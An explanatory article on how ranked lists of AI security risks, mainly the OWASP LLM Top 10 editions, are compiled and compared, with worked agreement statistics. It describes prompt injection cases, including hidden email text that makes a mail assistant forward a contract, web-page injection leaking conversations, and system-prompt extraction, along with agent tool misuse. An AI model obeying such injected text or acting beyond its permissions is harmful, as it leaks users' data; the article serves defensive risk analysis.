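# Ranked lists of AI security risks: how they are compiled and how far they agree

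## What a ranked list of AI security risks is

A ranked list of AI security risks sets out, in order of importance, the ways AI systems can fail or be attacked. Security bodies, companies and survey firms publish these lists, often limited to ten items, and security teams use them to decide what to protect first. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications (the OWASP LLM list), which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has published in 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions. Each named risk on a list is called an entry. The first entry in the 2026 edition is prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, and the last is improper output handling.

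Compilers of these lists use different evidence. Some collect practitioners' votes, while others count reported failures or draw on what they see among their own customers. Two lists can therefore rank the same risk very differently without either compiler having made a mistake, so a reader who wants to act on a list needs to know what its ranking measures.

### The model and the application

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows from it. On its own it cannot open a file, look up a customer or send anything. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or a programming assistant, is the software that developers build around the model. It collects the user's request, adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), passes both to the model and then uses the reply. Engineers call all the text that the model receives for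 one request its context.

Much of what can go wrong with an AI model depends on the software around it. A model that makes up a fact in a chat window misleads one reader, but if it has write access to a company's database, it can destroy records.

Most of that reach comes from three additions. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application first searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context. The search usually uses embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Tools are functions that the model can ask the application to run, such as checking a calendar or sending a message. An agent is an application in which the model repeatedly chooses its own next step. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the software as calling the model repeatedly and using the output of earlier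 calls to direct later ones. The security specialist Eilon Cohen told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one user request can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations that the user doesn't see.

### Weakness, vulnerability, threat, incident and risk

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads and summarises incoming mail, searches the mailbox and sends replies. A stranger emails an employee. The last line of the message, which she can't see because it is white text on a white background, instructs the assistant to forward the newest contract to an outside address. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the line and sends the contract.

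The *weakness* here is a type of flaw that recurs across many products. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one run of text, and nothing inside the model reliably separates them. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language guide to the list, reports that OWASP states this in its entry on prompt injection. The manipulation can come from the user or, as SC Media explains, from outside content that someone asks the model to process. Security writers call the second kind indirect prompt injection, and the white text is an example.

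A *vulnerability* is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product. This assistant feeds strangers' mail to the model and lets the model send mail without anyone's approval. The vendor can fix that, for instance by making the employee confirm every message to a new address, but the underlying weakness will remain. Two public reference works make the same distinction. CWE lists types of weakness, and CVE gives a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability.

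The *threat* is anyone or anything that might exploit the vulnerability, in this case the stranger and anybody else who knows the trick. The *incident* is a specific event, here the leak of the contract. Incidents are hard to count because the company may never notice the leak, or may notice and keep quiet.

*Risk* combines how likely such an event is with how much harm it would do. The same vulnerability in an assistant is a small risk to a gardening club and a large one to a law firm. People who compile ranked lists cannot know each reader's situation, so the order describes an average situation at best.

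The difference between weakness and risk also explains OWASP's general advice. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a line from the 2026 edition: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP wants developers to design the rest of the system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, summarises the practical recommendations of Steve Wilson, the founder of the list. Developers should give the model read-only tools where they can and run its requests within the user's own permissions. They should also put a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and have a person approve whatever is hard to reverse. None of these measures helps the model distinguish instructions from the text it is given to read. Approval alone would still probably have stopped the contract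 from leaving the company, provided the employee read the request before she clicked.

The trick also works through channels other than email. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes a passage from the 2026 edition about issue trackers, feedback forms and support tickets. An outsider plants text in one of these, and the user's model acts on it with the model's higher privileges, copying out code or databases that the outsider could not reach directly.

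### OWASP and the standing of its lists

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that programmers have long known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the LLM list as the equivalent for software built on language models. The foundation's GenAI Security Project maintains the LLM list. In its September 2026 announcement, OWASP counted more than 30,000 project members on LinkedIn and named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new industry sponsors. Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind. People who sell protection against a risk have a stake in where it ranks. That is a good reason to look at how OWASP arrived at the order, though it does not make the order wrong.

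The lists are awareness documents. They are meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) also addresses the current edition to software architects and chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's defences. OWASP counted over 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, which shows interest but not how many readers changed anything as a result.

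Companies don't have to comply with an OWASP list, and they owe OWASP no penalty if they ignore an entry such as prompt injection. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is binding. Since 11 September 2026, Constantin reports, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product have had 24 hours to warn their national response team and 72 hours to file a fuller notification. Fines reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

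The list has more influence than its legal status suggests. Lambros and Wilson (2026), the list's two leads, write in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that organisations use it to decide which risks get a control, a test case or an audit line. Corporate buyers put the entries into the security questionnaires they send to software suppliers. Google has also adopted the wording. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, an Android Developers page of advice for people who write phone apps, opens with a paragraph headed "OWASP Risk Description".

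The 2026 edition makes this kind of borrowing easier. Invicti reports that an appendix matches the ten entries to nine other frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. An auditor who already uses one of those frameworks can look up where each OWASP entry belongs in it. Rank matters once people use a list to set budgets and plan tests, because a team with money for three controls this year may well stop reading after the third entry.

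### The ten entries of the 2026 edition

OWASP labels each entry with a number and a year, and both are needed to identify a risk, since LLM07:2025 was System Prompt Leakage and LLM07:2026 is Misinformation. Readers can easily pick up the wrong edition. When Eric checked OWASP's site on 5 August 2026 and again a week later, the list's landing page still showed the 2025 entries and a statement that no newer version existed, although the 2026 document was already available elsewhere on the site.

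The ten entries below are in their published order. The definitions condense those of Eric, Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with OWASP.

| Entry | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | Text from a user, or from material the model reads, changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals personal data, passwords, trade secrets or other confidential material. |
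| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, so a bad output becomes a damaging action. |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from a third party is faulty, or an attacker has tampered with it. |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data that shapes the model or its document store, perhaps to plant a hidden trigger. |
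| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | The application sets no effective limit on use, so an attacker can knock it offline, run up its bill or copy the model through mass queries. |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | The model produces false but credible content, and a person or a program acts on it. |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract or reconstruct instructions, tool descriptions or policy text that the developer meant only the model to see. |
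| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer behind retrieval let attackers plant false results or learn what is in other customers' documents. |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | The application passes the model's output unchecked to a browser, database or command line, which may run it as code. |

The ten entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack method, excessive agency is a design fault, and sensitive information disclosure is a result. The 2026 edition reflects these differences in a diagram, which Eric describes as a set of rings with ways into the system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the core. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses and improper output handling are in the middle ring because they usually determine how far an attack gets and seldom start one.

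The theft of the contract fits all of the top three entries. The white text was a prompt injection, it worked because the assistant could send mail unsupervised (excessive agency), and it led to the disclosure of sensitive information. Anyone who sorts incidents by entry must either pick one entry or count the theft more than once, and that choice will change the ranking.

Misinformation fits the security vocabulary least well because it needs no attacker and no tool. A model can cause harm by inventing a passage in a summary that somebody then believes. Lambros and Wilson distinguish a vulnerability in a language model from a harm that an AI system causes. A biased hiring tool, for example, does real damage, but it may contain no language model and nothing for an intruder to exploit. Many of the AI incidents the public hears about are harms of this sort, and anyone compiling a security list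 has to decide whether to include them.

OWASP publishes a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which first appeared in December 2025. The mail assistant falls under both this list and the LLM list. The LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, according to Invicti, and the agentic list covers it as an actor that uses tools and carries memory from one session to the next.

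### Four kinds of document

Besides ranked lists, three other kinds of document shape opinion about which AI security risks matter. An opinion survey reports what share of a sample of people, often executives or security staff, named each worry. A report on a company's own data counts what a security firm's products or testers found among its customers. A catalogue names and groups risks or attack techniques without ranking them by importance. Examples of catalogues are MITRE ATLAS, which describes techniques for attacking AI systems, and the AI Risk Repository, which, as Lambros and Wilson note, brings together 777 risks from 43 published taxonomies.

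A reader can ask at least four questions of these documents, and the answers about the hidden instruction in the email differ. Someone who wants to know what people in the field fear should look at a survey, or at a ranked list based on votes. People may fear an attack before there is much evidence of it, which is useful when the attack is new and has left few traces, but misleading when respondents are repeating what they recently read. Someone who wants to know how common the attack is needs counts, either from a company's own data or from an incident record, which is a dated collection of publicly reported failures or flaws. Counts miss anything that nobody noticed or published, and a company's data cover only its own customers.

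A ranking by harm has to weight each case by its severity, and someone has to choose the weights. A thousand assistants that forward newsletters to the wrong person may do less harm than one that forwards a merger agreement. The compiler of a top ten also has to leave some risks out, whereas a catalogue can list anything possible, including attacks that have succeeded only in a laboratory, without ranking them. OWASP's working group considered twenty candidate entries for 2026. It merged four into broader entries and left six new ones off the published list.

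Ranked lists are the hardest of the four to interpret because a list numbered one to ten looks the same whether votes, counts or severity scores produced it. The 2026 OWASP LLM list combines two of these, with three-quarters of the weight on a practitioner vote and a quarter on incidents, so its order reflects both what experts fear and what has happened.

Lists differ in the names they use for risks as well as in their methods. What OWASP calls "sensitive information disclosure" may appear in a survey as "data leakage", and a catalogue may split it into half a dozen techniques. To compare two rankings, someone first has to draw up a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one document to those of another, and decide what to do with entries that have no match.

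## When two lists can be said to agree

Two ranked lists can agree on which risks to include, on how to rank them, or on both. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the OWASP LLM list name the same ten risks, but eight of them changed places, as Real Python notes. Both kinds of agreement depend on the crosswalk, which matches the entries in one list to those in the other. Matching entries is harder than it looks, and the choices made in doing so can greatly change how far the lists appear to agree.

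### Entries that overlap

Matching is hard because one event can fit several entries. The theft of the contract, for example, fitted three. OWASP's entries mix causes, consequences and places in the system, such as the vector store, and a single attack usually involves all of these.

In version 1.1 of the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2023), the entries on prompt injection and insecure output handling include almost the same attack as an example. In the first, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and text on the page makes the model insert an image link that carries a summary of the conversation to an outside server. In the second, a website summariser reads a page containing a prompt injection and sends sensitive content to an attacker's server. Someone reporting such an attack could reasonably file it under either entry, or under sensitive information disclosure, which is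 probably what the victim would call it.

List-makers try to settle such cases with boundary rules. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, summarises several from the 2026 edition. Improper output handling covers the unsafe use of a model's output, misinformation covers output that is wrong, and checks on what goes into the model belong under prompt injection. Vector and embedding weaknesses cover attacks on the similarity search itself, many of which work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. By that rule, a planted document that contains hidden commands is prompt injection, while one that only pushes the right answer out of the search results is a vector weakness.

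The rules help less with real incidents. Lambros and Wilson found that many incidents involve both prompt injection and hidden context exposure, because attackers read the hidden instructions to write a better injection. Their clearest example of overlap is a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It fits misinformation because the content is misleading, "weaponized LLM abuse" because somebody made it as a weapon, and "cross-modal safety bypass" because it works through video. The last two categories were candidates for the 2026 list. Human reviewers also found these cases hard to sort, so a better sorting program would not remove the problem.

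Another compiler might reasonably organise a whole list by consequence, with entries such as data loss, fraud and downtime. Prompt injection would not appear on it. Even if the compiler had studied the same attacks as OWASP and agreed on how dangerous they were, the two lists would share hardly any entries.

### Splitting and merging

How broadly an entry is defined also affects its rank. Suppose an incident record contains 120 cases of prompt injection, 90 of information disclosure and 70 of excessive agency, so prompt injection ranks first. The compiler then splits prompt injection into direct injection, which the user types, and indirect injection, with 65 and 55 cases respectively. Information disclosure now ranks first and excessive agency second, with the two forms of injection third and fourth, even though the incidents are the same.

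Merging entries has the opposite effect. If the compiler keeps prompt injection whole and combines the other two entries into one called "damage by over-privileged applications", the new entry has 160 cases and ranks first. A compiler can produce any of these three orders, without meaning to mislead anyone, by choosing how finely to divide the subject.

Splitting a risk into two entries also divides its votes when each voter names a single biggest worry. If half of the people worried about injection pick one form and half pick the other, a risk that fewer people fear can overtake both. When voters score every entry separately, both forms of injection may get top marks, take two of the ten places and displace the entry that would otherwise have been tenth.

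OWASP has split an entry in this way. The 2023 text treats extracting the system prompt as a form of prompt injection, and one of its attack scenarios is a user who asks a model to repeat its instructions. The 2025 edition gave this its own entry, System Prompt Leakage. OWASP (2024) said it added the entry because of real exploits and strong demand from the community. Prompt injection still ranked first, but anyone counting incidents by entry could now put a leaked system prompt under either one.

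### The twenty candidates of 2026

The working group had to decide on a larger scale which risks to split or merge for the 2026 edition. Ten of the twenty candidates were the 2025 entries, and the group merged four narrower risks into them.

Respan reports that OWASP merged the four into other categories. Attacks that hide instructions in images or audio went into Prompt Injection, and swapping one model file for another went into Supply Chain. Misuse of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to strip out safety behaviour or plant triggers went into Data and Model Poisoning, and insecure code written by AI assistants went into Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain.

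Lambros and Wilson describe separate rules for combining incident rates and votes when a narrow entry is folded into a broad one. Incident rates are added, so if the broad entry has a rate of 3 and the narrow one a rate of 2, the combined entry has a rate of 5. Votes do not add in this way, so the combined entry keeps the better of the two ranks. If practitioners ranked the broad entry sixth and the narrow one eleventh, the combined entry is ranked sixth.

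Either rule can improve the broad entry's figure but not worsen it. This gives entries that absorbed a candidate some advantage over those that did not. The advantage did not guarantee a high rank, since Improper Output Handling absorbed a candidate and still finished last.

The six new candidates that missed the published list include persistent memory poisoning and the exploitation of tool connections that use MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content in the memory that an application carries from one session to the next. Practitioners ranked these risks fourth and seventh among the twenty candidates, well above misinformation, which made the list. The published ten are therefore not simply the ten candidates with the best scores. Both risks seem to belong on OWASP's separate agentic list.

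If a survey ranks agent memory near the top and the OWASP LLM list has no entry for it, the most likely reason is that the two lists differ in scope, not that OWASP considers the risk low.

### The entries from 2023 to 2026

The table below shows each entry's rank in the three editions, with a dash where an edition had no such entry. It combines OWASP's pages with Respan's account of how the entries moved.

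| Entry (latest name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Renames, mergers and changes of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Lost system prompt extraction to a new entry in 2025; gained image and audio attacks in 2026 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | By 2026 includes leaks through logs, tool calls and response timing |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Took over part of Insecure Plugin Design in 2025 |
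| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | "Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" in 2023; took over the rest of Insecure Plugin Design |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | "Training Data Poisoning" in 2023; gained fine-tuning subversion in 2026 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | "Model Denial of Service" in 2023; absorbed Model Theft in 2025 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | "Overreliance" in 2023 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 | New in 2025 as "System Prompt Leakage"; renamed and widened in 2026 |
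| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | New in 2025 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | "Insecure Output Handling" in 2023; gained insecure AI-written code in 2026 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – | Removed in 2025; contents divided between two entries |
| Model Theft | 10 | – | – | Merged into Unbounded Consumption in 2025 |

Several rows depend on a judgement that another reader might make differently. Real Python describes model theft as dropped in 2025, whereas Respan describes it as merged. The 2025 entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, mostly supports Respan. It lists model theft among the possible results of uncontrolled use and gives examples in which an attacker clones a model by sending it large numbers of queries. But the 2023 entry also covered unauthorised access to a model and copying it. An intruder who copies a model's files off a server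 doesn't need to query it, so "merged" is doubtful for that kind of theft.

Misinformation is a looser match for the 2023 entry, Overreliance. Overreliance concerned people and systems that trust a model too much, while the later entry concerns the false output itself. These are two parts of the same failure, but a compiler interested in training staff might well treat them as separate risks.

An entry can keep its name while its definition changes. Prompt Injection is number 1 in all three columns, but a team that tested for it in 2023 would have to test for more in 2026. The 2023 definition required an attacker who manipulates the model through crafted input. The 2025 definition covers any user prompt that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, so a user can set it off by accident. SC Media describes OWASP's 2023 account as narrow and closely linked to jailbreaks, where users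 persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. That is a little unfair, because the 2023 text already described instructions hidden in websites and files.

### Measuring overlap

The simplest measure of whether two lists contain the same risks is their overlap, the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries on the two lists together. Statisticians call it the Jaccard index. For lists A and B,

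$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{entries on both A and B}}{\text{distinct entries on A or B}}$$

It runs from 0, when the lists have nothing in common, to 1, when they have the same entries in any order.

If renamed entries count as the same, the 2023 and 2025 editions share eight entries. Two entries appear only in 2023 and two only in 2025, so the overlap is 8 of 12 distinct entries, or 0.67.

A strict reader might accept a match only where the name stayed the same. Four entries pass that test, counting Supply Chain, which lost the word "Vulnerabilities", and the overlap drops to 4/16, or 0.25. A generous reader would treat the two lost entries of 2023 as parts of the entries that absorbed them. The 2023 edition then has only eight separate risks, all of which appear in 2025, and the overlap rises to 8/10, or 0.80. Because the same two documents can produce such different figures, an overlap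 figure is close to meaningless unless the matching rule is given with it.

### Measuring order

Two common measures describe how closely two lists agree on the order of the entries they share. Both run from −1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. A value near 0 means the two orders have no consistent relationship.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each entry moved. For each of the n entries, take the difference d between its two places and square it, then put the sum of the squares into the formula

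$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

From 2025 to 2026, Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure kept their ranks. Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Hidden Context Exposure, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses each moved 1 place. Misinformation moved 2, Excessive Agency 3, Unbounded Consumption 4 and Improper Output Handling 5. The squares of these moves add up to 58. With ten entries, rho is 1 − (6 × 58)/(10 × 99), or about 0.65.

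Kendall's tau looks at pairs. Take any two entries and ask whether both lists put the same one higher. If C is the number of pairs in the same order on both lists and D the number in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Ten entries make 45 pairs. Between 2025 and 2026, 12 of these pairs reversed and 33 did not, so tau is (33 − 12)/45, or about 0.47. Tau is usually lower than rho for the same two lists, so a rho from one study is not comparable with a tau from another. Tau is easier to interpret, though. Here it means that two entries picked at random from the 2025 edition have a 73% chance (33 in 45) of being in the same order in 2026.

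Entries with no match are usually left out and the rest renumbered. For the 2023 and 2025 lists, that leaves eight entries, which form 28 pairs. Of these, 18 kept their order and 10 reversed, so Kendall's tau is (18 − 10)/28, or about 0.29.

This approach ignores entries that appear on only one list. Two lists that shared only two entries would have a tau of 1 if those entries were in the same order. One alternative is to rank each missing entry joint last on the list that lacks it. With the version of tau that allows for ties, tau for 2023 and 2025 then becomes 0.37. Neither treatment is wrong, but anyone who reports the order of shared entries should also report the overlap.

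These are the results for all three pairs of editions, with renamed entries counted as the same:

| Editions compared | Overlap of full lists | Overlap of top threes | Rho, shared entries | Tau, shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2025 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 2023 and 2026 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

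The bottom row shows that of the 28 pairs of risks shared by the 2023 and 2026 editions, 14 kept their order and 14 reversed, so a pair's order in 2023 does not help predict its order in 2026. Improper Output Handling, which fell from second place to tenth, accounts for six of the 14 reversals.

### Weighted kappa

Readers often care less about exact places than about broad bands, such as "fix now", "fix this year" and "watch". Cohen's weighted kappa measures agreement on bands and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Its formula is

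$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here o is the share of entries that one list puts in band i and the other in band j, and e is the share expected there by chance, given the band sizes. The penalty w is 0 when the bands are the same and grows with the distance between them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

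If the 2025 and 2026 editions are each divided into a top three, a middle three and a bottom four, four entries change band. Excessive Agency replaced Supply Chain in the top three, and Unbounded Consumption replaced Improper Output Handling in the middle three. Each of the four moved by one band, so with a penalty of 1 per band, the average penalty across the ten entries is 0.4.

By chance alone, 18% of entries would fall in the top band on one list and the middle band on the other, and 24% would fall in the middle band on one and the bottom band on the other, each with a penalty of 1. Another 24% would fall in the top band on one list and the bottom band on the other, with a penalty of 2. The average penalty expected by chance is 0.18 + 0.24 + (2 × 0.24) = 0.90, compared with the observed 0.4, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.9, or about 0.56.

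This result depends on the choice of bands and penalties. Some analysts square the penalty, so that a jump of two bands has a penalty of 4 instead of 2. The expected penalty then rises to 1.38 while the observed one stays at 0.4, and kappa for the same two lists becomes 0.71. If each place is its own band and the penalties are squared, weighted kappa equals Spearman's rho exactly. Lambros and Wilson used weighted kappa to compare practitioners' votes with recorded incidents, and got 0.20.

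### What ten entries can and cannot support

All of these figures are unstable when the lists are short. In the comparison of 2025 with 2026, removing Improper Output Handling and renumbering the other nine entries raises rho from 0.65 to 0.80. Removing Prompt Injection instead lowers it to 0.52. A different merging decision could easily have added or removed one entry, which is enough to turn moderate agreement into strong agreement.

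The order within the list can also be less certain than the numbering suggests. Lambros and Wilson concluded that their data could not separate the last four entries of 2026 and declined to rank them, although the published edition does. Depending on how those four are ordered, rho between 2025 and 2026 ranges from 0.64 to 0.79. The published order gives a value near the bottom of that range.

Two lists can also appear to agree by chance. Two random orders of ten entries produce a tau at least as far from zero as 0.47 about 7 times in 100. With eight entries, the number shared by the 2023 and 2025 lists, random orders produce a tau at least as far from zero as 0.29 about 40 times in 100, so 0.29 alone is hardly evidence of agreement.

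Rho and tau also treat every part of the list alike. Swapping the third and fourth entries lowers them exactly as much as swapping the ninth and tenth, but only the first swap matters to a team that can afford just three controls. For such a team, the overlap of the top threes is a better measure. From 2025 to 2026 it was only 0.50, even though the full lists had identical entries. With so few entries, however, a single replacement lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.50.

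None of the measures can explain a change in order. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third between 2025 and 2026. Developers gave models more tools to act with during that time, which could have increased the risk. OWASP also began weighing incidents alongside votes, and a new method can reorder a list even when the risks haven't changed. Infosecurity Magazine presents the rise as reflecting practitioners' opinion, while Respan says that votes and incidents agreed, and a rho of 0.65 is compatible with either account.

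Two lists that agree can still both be wrong. Their agreement is good evidence that they are right when the compilers worked independently, since they are unlikely to have made the same mistakes by accident. It is much weaker evidence when one compiler had read the other's list, and successive OWASP editions are an extreme case. Lambros and Wilson name anchoring to last year's list as one of the biases of an expert vote. People who have seen prompt injection at number one for years may put it there again partly out of habit, and the next edition will then resemble the last even if nobody has learned anything new.

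## Ranking by expert vote

The compiler of a ranked list based on votes has to decide who may propose risks, who may vote, what voters put on the ballot and how to combine the ballots. These choices affect the order of the list and how much trust that order deserves, and OWASP has made them differently in each edition of its LLM list.

### From ballots to an order

Voters can choose only among the risks that were proposed for the ballot. They may tick the risks they think belong on the list, put the risks in order, or give each one a score. Ticks provide the least information, because a risk that everyone would put tenth gets as many ticks as one that everyone would put first.

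Even when voters rank every risk, the result depends on the arithmetic. Suppose five practitioners rank four risks, and the compiler gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. These ballots are invented:

| Risk | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Median rank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
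| Information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Data poisoning | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection has the best median rank. Three of the five voters put it first, so the middle one of its five ranks, sorted from best to worst, is 1 however low the other two placed it. Ranking by points instead puts information disclosure first, because no voter placed it below second.

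A single voter who strongly favors one risk usually has little effect on its median rank. If voter 4 sells protection against data poisoning and moves that risk from third to first, its points rise from 9 to 11 and it overtakes supply chain, which falls to 9. Data poisoning's median rank stays at 3. But when the group is divided, one changed vote can move the median a long way. If voter 3 moved prompt injection from first to last, its median rank would drop from 1 to 4. Medians also produce ties, as in the bottom two rows, which the compiler must then break some other way.

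### The 2023 edition

The LLM list began with a draft that a chatbot wrote. Steve Wilson describes this in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. In the spring of 2023 he collected research papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. He gave it a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asked for a top ten for language models in a similar format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who wrote the first OWASP Top 10 and was chief technology officer of Contrast Security. Williams encouraged him, but Wilson had not told him that a machine had produced most of the list.

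OWASP describes a later and much larger human effort, by a team of nearly 500 experts with over 125 active contributors. The team brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. Sub-teams then worked on each entry and submitted it to public review.

A draft modelled on the web list may have steered the group towards risks that resemble web flaws. Insecure Output Handling, second in 2023, is probably the entry a web developer would find most familiar. But the group wrote up 43 threats, so it clearly looked well beyond any draft of ten. It also had little besides judgement to go on. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the group first made the list.

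### The 2025 edition

OWASP spread the work on the next edition over most of 2024. By July, contributors had voted on the existing entries and on new ones they had proposed. OWASP (2024) then planned to merge and cut down the candidates by 1 August, hold a ranking vote by 1 September and publish on 1 October. It also put the raw results of the first votes online.

Prompt injection did well in those votes, as expected, and risks from agents were gaining support. The candidates overlapped a good deal. Two concerned agents with too much autonomy, and two others concerned leaked system prompts. Krishna Sankar, who edited the project's newsletter, suggested dividing the system prompt problem among three existing entries. OWASP instead gave it its own entry in the final edition, and dealt with agents by expanding the Excessive Agency entry.

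In October, OWASP (2024) asked newsletter readers to choose their ten favourites from the 12 remaining candidates by the 15th. Readers could vote by following a link, and the invitation set no test of expertise. It advised them to read a summary of the changes first, which presented retrieval-augmented generation, backdoor attacks and system prompt leakage as key new entries. Two of those three subjects became entries in the published list. Both may well have deserved their places, but telling readers which candidates were important just before they voted could bias the result.

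Asking voters to choose ten risks from 12 is also a weak way to rank them. If 100 people each choose ten, the average risk gets 83 votes, and the ranking depends mostly on which two each voter leaves out. The votes can show which risks have the least support, but they cannot distinguish a voter's first choice from their tenth.

### The 2026 edition

Lambros and Wilson report that about 29 respondents scored each candidate for importance on the 2026 ballot, and that these scores yielded a median rank for each candidate. The vote had three-quarters of the weight in the final order.

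Some positions in the vote were much more certain than others. Lambros and Wilson put prompt injection first, with a plausible range of first to second. Persistent memory poisoning came fourth, with a range of second to seventh. Misinformation came 13th, with a range of ninth to 16th, so the vote alone doesn't show whether practitioners would include it in a top ten.

The 29 people who scored the risks are far fewer than the contributors OWASP describes publicly. OWASP presents the 2026 edition as the work of "hundreds of AI security experts", and ReversingLabs reports that its project leaders describe hundreds of practitioners weighing in on what matters most. IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* gives a figure of over 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries for the whole project in 2025. These numbers need not conflict, because people can draft, review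 or debate an entry without scoring the candidates, and the leaders' remark also covers earlier editions. Only the figure of 29 specifically counts people who scored the risks. However, Lambros and Wilson analysed the ranking before publication, so the published list could rest on further votes.

A group of 29 specialists may judge better than hundreds of casual voters, but three colleagues who share a view would make up about a tenth of it. Their influence would be greatest on the three entries that Lambros and Wilson placed by the vote alone for lack of usable incident data: Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption.

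### The list for agents

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, also rests on expert judgement, though perhaps not on a vote. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but that they wanted to go deeper into the security of agents. OWASP had been publishing preparatory documents since February 2025, including a catalogue of threats to agents and ways to counter them. The group then released an early draft, received thousands of comments and had national cybersecurity agencies and others review the text. A separate board of experts included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon Web Services.

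OWASP (2025) reports over 100 contributors and more than a year of work, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors. Both accounts describe research, comments and expert review, but neither mentions a ballot or a scoring rule, so it would be rash to read much into the order of adjacent entries.

The table below lists the ten entries with the incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite. The last column matches entries to those in the 2026 LLM list by comparing their definitions, and a strict reader might accept fewer matches.

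| Entry | Name | What goes wrong | Incident cited | Nearest LLM entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions turn the agent to an attacker's purpose, such as stealing data | EchoLeak | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far outside its intended scope | – | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
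| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons components that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit | LLM04:2026 Supply Chain |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language ends up running as code on the machine | AutoGPT remote code execution | LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling |
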